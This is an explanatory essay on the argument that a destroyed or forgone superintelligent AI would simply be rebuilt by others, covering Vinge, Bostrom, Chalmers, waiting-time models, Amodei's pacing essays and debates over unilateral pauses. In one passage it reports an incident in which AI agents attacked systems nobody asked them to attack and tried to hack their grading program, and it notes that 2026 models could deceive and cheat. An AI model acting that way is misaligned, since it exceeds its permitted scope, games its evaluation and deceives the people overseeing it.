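# If one superintelligent AI were destroyed, would someone build another? The "sooner or later someone will build it again" argument

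## The argument and what it assumes

The rebuilding argument is that destroying one powerful AI, or deciding not to build it, only delays its creation, because other people can and will build it. The argument is usually about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

The simplest form of the argument is a thought experiment. A researcher working alone works out how to build a superintelligent system and builds it. Then someone destroys it, perhaps a government, a rival, or the researcher after second thoughts. Anyone who accepts the rebuilding argument will say that the world has gained only time, because the science the researcher read is still in print, the chips are still on sale, and sooner or later another person will put them together in the same way.

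People reason similarly about a developer who holds back voluntarily ("if we don't, someone else will"). An important difference is that everyone knows such a system can exist after one has been destroyed, whereas a developer who holds back leaves that question open.

### Four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligent system is possible.
2. The ingredients of the first one are available to other people.
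3. Some of those people want to build one.
4. No lasting barrier stops them.

Therefore someone will build it again.

The assumption that someone who has the capacity to do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, connects the premises. The philosopher David Chalmers makes it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). Premise 2 is about capacity, premise 3 about motivation and premise 4 about circumstances. Chalmers admits that the line between capacity and circumstances is blurry. A group without enough chips might lack the capacity or might face unfavourable circumstances, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which.

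Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for whatever keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back a long way, or people could decide that they do not want superintelligence and block the research. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent the outcome, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. Similarly, if "no lasting barrier" in Premise 4 just means "nothing that will in fact prevent a rebuild", the argument is circular. To have any content, the premise must be a claim about particular barriers, such as export controls, treaties or the cost of the project, and about how long each would last.

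In the thought experiment, the first system has already settled premise 1. The other three are open, and premise 3 is less certain than it looks, because what people want here depends on what they expect of each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on whether the United States should race to build superintelligence, models the contest between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing and races only if it believes that the others will. If that is right, belief in the rebuilding argument helps make premise 3 true, because a government that is sure someone will rebuild the system has a reason to do it first. Chalmers heard this reasoning at the West Point military academy, in a discussion that the forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes at length. The consensus among the cadets and staff was that the US government would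 not try to prevent the creation of AI beyond the human level, despite the risks, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

A first success would also change what others believe about premise 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which race when both are confident that superintelligence is achievable and neither fears catastrophe too much. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational, because neither state can be sure there is anything to win. A first system would remove most of that uncertainty, even if it were destroyed after a week. But if people destroyed it because they had lost control of it, fear of catastrophe might grow along with confidence, and in the same model, states that fear catastrophe enough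 prefer to pause.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how competition could lead the world to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. The paper names three conditions that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defence. Assadi finds it hard to see what would stop the pressure if all three were missing. These conditions are demanding, which makes premise 4 quite plausible. But Assadi is writing about competitive pressure in general, and blocking one technology might require less, particularly if it needs scarce equipment.

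### What there is to rebuild

Premise 2 depends on what the ingredients are. A present-day AI model consists of weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than by hand, starting from arbitrary values. The program predicts the next word in a piece of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this an enormous number of times is called pretraining. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good answers, on people's ratings of the model's outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and on tasks where the software reinforces whatever led to success.

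*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026), an essay against the idea that superintelligence is bound to come, gives a short chronology of these methods. Between 2020 and 2023 everyone was scaling up pretraining. Instruction training and RLHF came in during 2022 and 2023, followed by synthetic data and then "reasoning" models, and since then the emphasis has been on reinforcement learning. Borretti says the same few companies and people keep using the same ideas, which shows how concentrated the field is. This observation both weakens and supports premise 2. Very few groups have the ingredients, but those few have much the same ones, and any of them would be well placed to repeat what another had done.

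All this training takes compute, a term for both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for a long time. Each use of the finished model takes far less compute.

Trained weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Rebuilding would therefore be necessary only if the destroyer had erased every copy. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and train it further. Even a record of a model's answers is useful, because a developer can train a second model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Erasing every copy of the weights would still leave the chips, the training code, the published research, any saved outputs and the researcher's memory, unless the destroyer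 destroyed those as well.

Rebuilding also gets easier over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If, for illustration, these methods halved the requirement every year, a training run that needed 1,000 chips in the year of the destruction would need about 31 five years later. A group that could not have built another superintelligence at first might then be able to, without making any discovery of its own. Whether one person could ever have the means to do so is a separate question. Borretti dismisses the lone genius with a laptop as a story about some other timeline.

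### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made an early and very strong version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used "singularity" for the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human and the old rules of history stop applying. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such machines therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

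This combines premises 3 and 4. The value of the technology supplies the motive to build it and also weakens the barrier, since every party that obeys a ban makes defection more attractive to the rest. Vinge was also confident because a barrier would have to block several routes to superhuman intelligence. Besides AI proper, it might come from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain.

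Vinge was much less sure of premise 1 than the slogan suggests. He accepted that the singularity may not happen at all. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before making up the difference. He nevertheless wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

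The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes two related but more guarded claims. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) judged it "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, assuming a world of many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, and a technology that needs no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Vinge's version makes no exception for technologies that do need them. This matters a great deal for AI, because the chips for a leading model are made in very large plants. The same paper describes a case close to the thought experiment, with nanotechnology in place of AI. One laboratory has just built the first general-purpose molecular assembler. Bostrom expects laboratories elsewhere to have assemblers soon, because all but the last few stages of the research are in the open literature.

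Bostrom (2009) then stated the general principle in *The Future of Humanity*, calling it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it. The reasoning is that if researchers ignore a direct route to some capability, they may still reach it by an indirect one, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, the choices of a few years, such as destroying one AI system, affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do.

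Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could fail. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. The second possibility bears on rebuilding. If a world permanently banned superintelligence but continued the rest of its science, that would be a counterexample to the conjecture, not a case covered by its proviso about efforts ceasing. Someone who cites the conjecture to show that no such ban can last is therefore assuming what they are trying to prove.

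### Eventually, soon, or whatever anyone does

"Someone will build it again" can mean at least three things: that a rebuild will happen eventually, that it will happen soon, say within a few years, or that it will happen whatever anyone does about it. People who use the argument often shift from one meaning to another.

"Eventually" is the weakest of the three claims, since it follows from either of the others and implies neither. "Soon" does not imply "whatever anyone does" either. A rebuild might be certain over a thousand years but very unlikely over ten. It might be likely within two years if governments do nothing, and unlikely if they act. The completion conjecture is an "eventually" claim with no timetable. Chalmers attaches loose dates to the arrival of superintelligence ("before long" means within centuries) and makes his claim conditional on the absence of defeaters. Vinge asserted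 all three claims, provided that superintelligence is possible. More recently, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want an international halt to the work, have argued that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", as Lawfare reports. They point, among other things, to companies that openly plan to build it and stand to profit. They are uncertain about exact timelines, and asking for a halt would be pointless if they thought it would happen whatever anyone did. Bostrom was less careful in 2002, when *Existential Risks* combined "eventually" with "whatever anyone does" by describing the dangers of superintelligence as ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what".

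Borretti's main objection is to this kind of slide. The word "inevitable", Borretti writes, "quantifies over the entire future of humanity", and over that span almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only for thermodynamic reasons. So a person can start from the plausible idea that humans will probably not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, and end up recommending that we build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since one is going to die someday, it might as well be today. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the word, so that an event is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within ten years. One can then ask for evidence. Borretti thinks superintelligence is not 10-inevitable.

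The objection seems to refute the step from "eventually" to "so we may as well do it now", but it does not show that a rebuild would be slow. Someone who believes that five laboratories are each a year or two from success is making a claim about the near future and has not equivocated. Answering that person requires knowing something about how quickly another superintelligent AI could be built.

### A simple model of the wait

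Suppose that after the destruction there are n groups capable of building the system again, and that each succeeds at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. Over a very short interval dt the chance that none of them succeeds is about 1 − nr·dt. Multiplying these chances together over T years gives exp(−nrT) for the probability that there is still no second system, so the chance of a rebuild within T years is

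1 − exp(−nrT).

The average wait is 1/(nr) years. With five groups and r = 0.1, the combined rate is 0.5 per year and the average wait is two years. The chance of a rebuild within five years is 1 − exp(−2.5), or 92%. If those figures were right, destroying the AI would have delayed a rebuild by about two years on average.

Suppose that a government eliminates four of the five groups. The rate falls to 0.1, the average wait rises to ten years, and the chance within five years drops to 39%, but the chance within fifty years is still above 99%. A lower constant rate lengthens the wait, but as long as the rate is above zero, the probability approaches 100% over time, which is the mathematical basis of "sooner or later".

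The rate might fall over time, though, as governments tighten controls, researchers leave the field or memory of the first system fades. When the rate varies, the formula replaces nrT with the rate added up over time (its integral), and a rebuild is certain in the long run only if that sum grows without limit. If the combined rate starts at 0.5 and decays as exp(−0.5t), the sum over all future time is exactly 1. The chance that someone ever rebuilds the system is then 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that nobody does.

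| Combined rate per year after the destruction | Chance of a rebuild within 5 years | Chance of a rebuild ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, constant | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1, constant | 39% | 100% |
| 0.5, halving every 5 years | 84% | 97% |
| 0.5·exp(−0.5t), halving about every 17 months | 60% | 63% |
| 0.5/(1 + 0.5t), falling ever more slowly | 71% | 100% |

A rebuild can be certain even if the rate falls steadily towards zero. This happens in the last row, where the rate falls too slowly for its sum over time to stay finite. If the rate halves every five years, there is still only a 3% chance that no one ever rebuilds.

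A rebuild is certain eventually only if the rate, summed over time, grows without limit, and it is likely soon only if the rate is high in the first few years. "Whatever anyone does" is the further claim that no policy can change the rate much. The formula can't be used to test that claim, because the rate is one of its inputs.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured r for superintelligence. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If Borretti is right that the leading companies share their people and methods, they may all get stuck at the same obstacle or all get past it within months of each other. At least one success is then less likely among five such groups than among five independent ones. Cheaper chips and algorithmic progress also push the rate up, by bringing in new groups and making existing ones more likely to succeed. If the single surviving group's rate of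 0.1 doubles every two years as methods improve, the chance of a rebuild within five years is 74% instead of 39%. A barrier lowers the rate only if its effect outpaces this growth. "Sooner or later" follows from the four premises unless a barrier drives the rate down quickly and keeps it falling.

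## The view that careful developers should build it first

Some people who accept the rebuilding argument conclude that the developers who worry most about superintelligence should be among the first to build it. If others will build it anyway, a cautious developer who stays out only gives up influence over how they do it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its own existence this way. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, the company calls its position a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to have only less careful ones there.

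Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case at more length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. The essay is about "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". According to him, the recipe is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computation. He argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no real means of enforcement.

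Amodei applies the rebuilding argument twice here, first to companies and then to states. "Nearly as fast" is a claim about the next few years, so Borretti's objection to reasoning from the distant future does not apply. Amodei also says that powerful AI was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented. Borretti objects to that kind of statement, but Amodei's practical advice does not depend on it.

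The advice in January was that democracies should deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment. That would slow those states by a few years, and democracies could use the time to build more carefully while staying ahead. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race between companies within democracies. So even this version of the argument does not support building as fast as possible.

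In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads its rivals to copy them. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Amodei says the plan is not for a careful company to use its place at the front to build the first superintelligence and make it safe.

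A company needs a lead to build a safe system first, but it can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this, though he thinks the leader can influence others more strongly. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company leading the race induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He thinks Anthropic's own "top" is still woefully inadequate.

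Others doubt that Amodei's description matches what Anthropic does. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to do safety research until its lead runs out, and then go on to superintelligence. CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed, but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps a company influence policy.

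### What changed Amodei's mind in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among them. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

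The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported opposing responses from two critics. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, denied that competition forces the companies to continue, writing that "they could just stop". The economist Christian Catalini thought competition was strong enough to defeat even a joint American slowdown, and asked why China would wait if the American laboratories slowed down.

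Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) borrows its term from game theory. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing no matter what the others do, so only enforcement helps, and a company that stops alone has little hope of persuading its rivals to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a trust dilemma, in which verification might be enough and a company that stops alone might persuade the others.

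By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

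He had also come to think that extra time was more useful than before. Slowing down in 2023 made little sense to him, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous system would go wrong. The models of 2026 could deceive and cheat, which made them useful to study. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, could now greatly reduce the risk.

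The proposal has three parts. Outside evaluators would get access to each company similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would, with government help, agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting model training.

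On 30 November Amodei went further and set out voluntary steps for Anthropic, which include pausing model launches and bringing in evaluators (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training any model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. It had already put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

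Amodei kept most of the rebuilding argument through these changes. He still believed that other people could build powerful AI and wanted to. In November he wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He also still called stopping "infeasible and undesirable". But his view of the barriers changed. In January he thought the only realistic slowdown was a slight one based on chip controls, and by September he wanted companies and governments to work together to limit the rate of progress.

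The larger change was in two judgements that the four premises leave out: how dangerous the next systems would be and how much good a delay would do. Someone can believe that stopping one developer only gains time and still think the time is well worth having. In January Amodei had said that much more significant action might be warranted if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and he evidently thought some had emerged over the summer.

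The case for building first also depends on being able to build safely, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this was possible. Some of his staff were less confident. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, left the company and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is compatible with Amodei's view, since building safely could be possible before anyone has a plan for it, but it weakens the claim that a careful developer's superintelligence would be much safer than anyone else's.

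Some people also doubted that the companies meant it. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complained that the companies kept releasing stronger models after agreeing that the frontier needed pacing. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

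### What stopping alone would gain

Replaceability is the extent to which others would do the same work if one developer stopped. Suppose the leading company is 12 months from a superintelligent system and the runner-up is 15 months away. If the leader stops for good and nothing else changes, the first system arrives three months later. If the leader only pauses, the delay is the length of the pause or the gap between the two companies, whichever is shorter. A six-week pause therefore delays the first system by at most six weeks, and a two-year pause delays it by only three months.

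The simple model of the wait in the previous section gives a similar result on average. If one of the model's five groups stops, the combined rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per year and the average wait rises from two years to two and a half. The wait grows by only half a year because there is a four in five chance that another group would have been first anyway.

Both calculations assume that the other developers carry on at the same speed, but they might speed up or slow down. The runner-up might hire the leader's staff and go faster. Or it might slow down because it had been learning from the leader, by copying published methods, training on the leader's outputs or seeing which approaches work. Others might also decide to stop. The table shows how much this matters, again with the leader 12 months away and the runner-up 15. The last two rows assume a one in five chance that the leader's example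 persuades everyone else to pause for two years, which adds 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 months on average.

| After the leader stops | Expected arrival of the first system | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up works 25% faster with the leader's former staff | Month 12 | None |
| Runner-up carries on at the same speed | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Runner-up loses a third of its speed without a leader to learn from | Month 22.5 | 10.5 months |
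| Same speed, with a one in five chance of a general two-year pause | Month 19.8 | 7.8 months |
| A third slower, with the same chance of a general pause | Month 27.3 | 15.3 months |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that the gap is only a few months can disagree about stopping. Someone who expects rivals to hire the leader's staff will think stopping won't cause any delay, while someone who thinks the rivals depend on the leader, or might stop too, could reasonably expect a delay of a year or more.

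Pausing one kind of work may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by his group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The group assumes that Anthropic continues its research and development during the delay, so the company can presumably apply what it learns to the later run and recover most of the lost time. Lifland and colleagues think the model slightly underestimates this effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

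They expect more delay from the 14-day wait. A waiting period probably has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model and interrupts the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, they predict a median delay of about two weeks before AI fully automates that research and about four weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has also suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. They predict that this would delay the first milestone by a median of about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. These medians all come from wide distributions.

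The two-to-three-day figure is good evidence against the claim that the delay substantially slowed progress towards dangerous AI. It is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment. Security is especially relevant to the rebuilding argument, because a rival who steals the leader's weights catches up immediately.

### Keeping a lead or stopping first

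In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which argues against the view that companies should "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander defines SURA as the view that any AI company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). On this view, employees who take alignment seriously should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever anyone else does.

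Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome therefore lies in Plan C, his label for everything else. Under Plan C, the safety-minded companies build as long a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. If the safety-minded companies had already stopped, nobody would be able to do this.

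In the example above, then, Alexander would have the leader keep its three months and use them at the end. If it stops today, the world also gets three months, but the company that reaches superintelligence has no lead to spend on safety. Amodei's point about weak models gives some support to waiting, since alignment research may be more productive when the system that researchers need to align is in front of them. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also sides with Alexander. Decker thinks that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused now the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.)

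The weak point of Plan C is the size of the lead. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month of lead to spend. Both leads would be far too short if alignment takes years, as Lifland and colleagues believe it does. They think only an international agreement could provide that much time. They want the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

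Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends a different form of stopping alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking a version with no plan for what happens if the race continues. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research as well. It decides for itself what the pause covers, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and offers to adapt the terms later so that others can join. Meanwhile, its researchers move to alignment and product work. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

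This answers much of the worry about replaceability. The company keeps its staff, so the runner-up cannot speed up by hiring them, and the company risks only the lead it uses up while waiting for a response. Suppose it waits one month and, as before, has a one in five chance of starting a general two-year pause. It then risks one month of its lead for an expected gain of 4.8 months for the world. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected gain is about a week, and the trade looks poor. How likely rivals are to follow is therefore central to the disagreement, and nobody has much evidence about it because no leading company has tried.

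Irving thinks it is harder than it looks to get companies to promise to pause if their rivals do. A company that makes this promise must later judge whether its rivals have really paused, using ambiguous evidence and some game theory, and companies do not usually act on evidence of that kind. There is less to interpret if a rival simply stops.

A comment by Roger Dearnaley, under StanislavKrym's post, puts the case for staying in the race into numbers. Suppose you think that things have an 80% chance of going well if your company builds the system quickly, and 60% if someone else does. Then stopping alone is a bad bet. The calculation is worth taking a little further. Let p be the chance that stopping leads to an agreed pause, and suppose that such a pause would make the chance of a good outcome 95%. Leaving aside any benefit from the delay itself, stopping is better if

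95p + 60(1 − p) > 80,

which means p must be above 57%. But this assumes that a company that stays in the race is certain to win it. If it has only a one in two chance of being first, staying in is worth 70% and the threshold for p drops to 29%. If both 60 and 80 are too optimistic, and the real figures are 10 and 12, stopping is better whenever p is above about 2% (or about 1%, if the company has an even chance of winning).

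The case for racing to build superintelligence is strong only for a company that expects to win and believes its own system would be far safer than a rival's. Every company has a motive to believe both. If two rivals each put their own chance of a good outcome at 80% and the other's at 60%, at least one is wrong, but both will feel justified in racing.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar complaint in moral terms. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says that Plan C is much the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because both rest on the idea that we are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. Alexander once distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Buterin argues that Plan C goes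 against everything Alexander used to say about this. Anyone can adopt a policy of racing if they think they are the more careful party, including people who are mistaken about themselves.

Mowshowitz concedes more to Alexander. He agrees that a global pause is the best outcome and may well not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about what follows for a particular company or employee. Plan C might collapse if every careful person quit, but one more resignation would not necessarily make it less likely to succeed. People who resign while raising the alarm draw attention to the danger, and work on capabilities uses up time that any plan needs. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even Plan C, though he is unsure of this. His reply seems right about individual resignations, but a leading company stopping altogether would be a much larger change, and Alexander's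 concern is stronger in that case.

Alexander replied to Buterin that he would always try first for a mutual pause, then for a pause among the safety-minded companies. He denied that the better side should surrender if both attempts fail. In the passage Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compares stopping unilaterally to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

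Pace, who finds Alexander's position distasteful, offers two other comparisons. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, intending to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would surely arrest the citizens too. In the second, you work on AI safety and a rival is building a doomsday device. Your company starts building one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether you should stay, or quit and condemn both.

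The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine would benefit from winning its war, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, but a doomsday device kills everyone no matter who built it. Alexander's comparisons therefore fit if careful developers have a good chance of controlling a superintelligence, and Pace's fit if they have almost none. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan makes it hard to be confident that their chance is good.

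### From "someone else will" to "I may"

If a particular company's refusal really would change almost nothing, is it permissible for the company to go ahead? The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the general form of this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that someone else would do it if he turned it down.

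Glover takes the excuse seriously. If the outcome really would be the same, an objection to taking the job has to rest on something else. But he thinks people are too quick to say that they make no difference. In his example, a hundred bandits find a hundred villagers about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, and each has plainly left someone hungry. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before.

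Glover concludes that when a harm comes in small amounts that add up, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice. If fifty decisions to go ahead with AI each bring superintelligence three days closer, together they bring it five months closer, and on this principle nobody can excuse a decision because three days is so little. The principle does not settle the case where someone else would have done the same harm in your place. There Glover would look at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. Irving's pause also relies on this kind of example.

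Some people would refuse to build it regardless. Glover discusses a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover does not accept the strict form of this principle, since it would let a person keep clean hands however much others suffered. Bernard Williams had been more sympathetic to such a refusal two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job researching it. If George declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. A utilitarian will say that George should take it. Williams objected that this ignores George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the commitments he lives by.

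George's situation resembles Anthropic's, with one important difference. There is only one job, so by taking it George keeps the zealous chemist out. A new AI company's rivals go on working, and it adds to the competition between them. In the earlier model with five groups, a sixth with the same rate of success cuts the expected wait from 24 months to 20, and the newcomer has a one in six chance of being first. If its system would have an 80% chance of turning out well, against 60% for the others, then joining raises the overall chance by about 3 percentage points but shortens the expected wait by four months. A person who thinks four months of alignment research would do more good than that should stay out, even if they are quite sure that someone else will build it. The Race to the Top is an attempt to improve this tradeoff by making the other five safer too, but a sixth competitor might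 also make them hurry.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which draws on Glover's bandits, Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no difference on its own. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit answered that they harmed him together, since he would have lived if both had acted differently. In the same way, each of five AI companies might correctly say that the other four would build superintelligence without it. If the result is a disaster, the five companies have still caused it together.

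Parfit holds that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In Amodei's view that group is large, because it includes Chinese developers as well as American ones. A company that accepts Parfit's reasoning may still be unable to prevent the harm alone, but it can no longer simply treat the other members' behaviour as fixed. It has a reason to seek an agreement that would bind the whole group, including itself.

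## The view that only a worldwide barrier would prevent a second system

Other people who accept the rebuilding argument conclude that everyone has to stop trying to build superintelligence. If many groups can build it, and it is dangerous no matter which of them does, then it does little good for one company to hold back or for one government to destroy one system.

Yudkowsky and Soares take this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky had made a version of the rebuilding argument three years earlier in *AGI Ruin*, where he expected five more developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Amodei also expects others to follow quickly, but he thinks a careful developer has a reasonable chance of building the system safely. Yudkowsky and Soares think a careful developer has almost no chance, so they see no point in building it first.

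Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from the book's claim that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match today's best systems, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to build superintelligence.

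Supporters of a worldwide barrier want it to last only until people can build superintelligence safely. Suppose that takes 30 years. In the simple model of the wait, a 90% chance of no superintelligence in that time requires a combined rate r that satisfies exp(−30r) = 0.9, so the barrier would have to lower r to about 0.0035 per year. The five groups in the earlier example had a combined rate of 0.5, which is about 140 times higher.

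### The vulnerable world hypothesis

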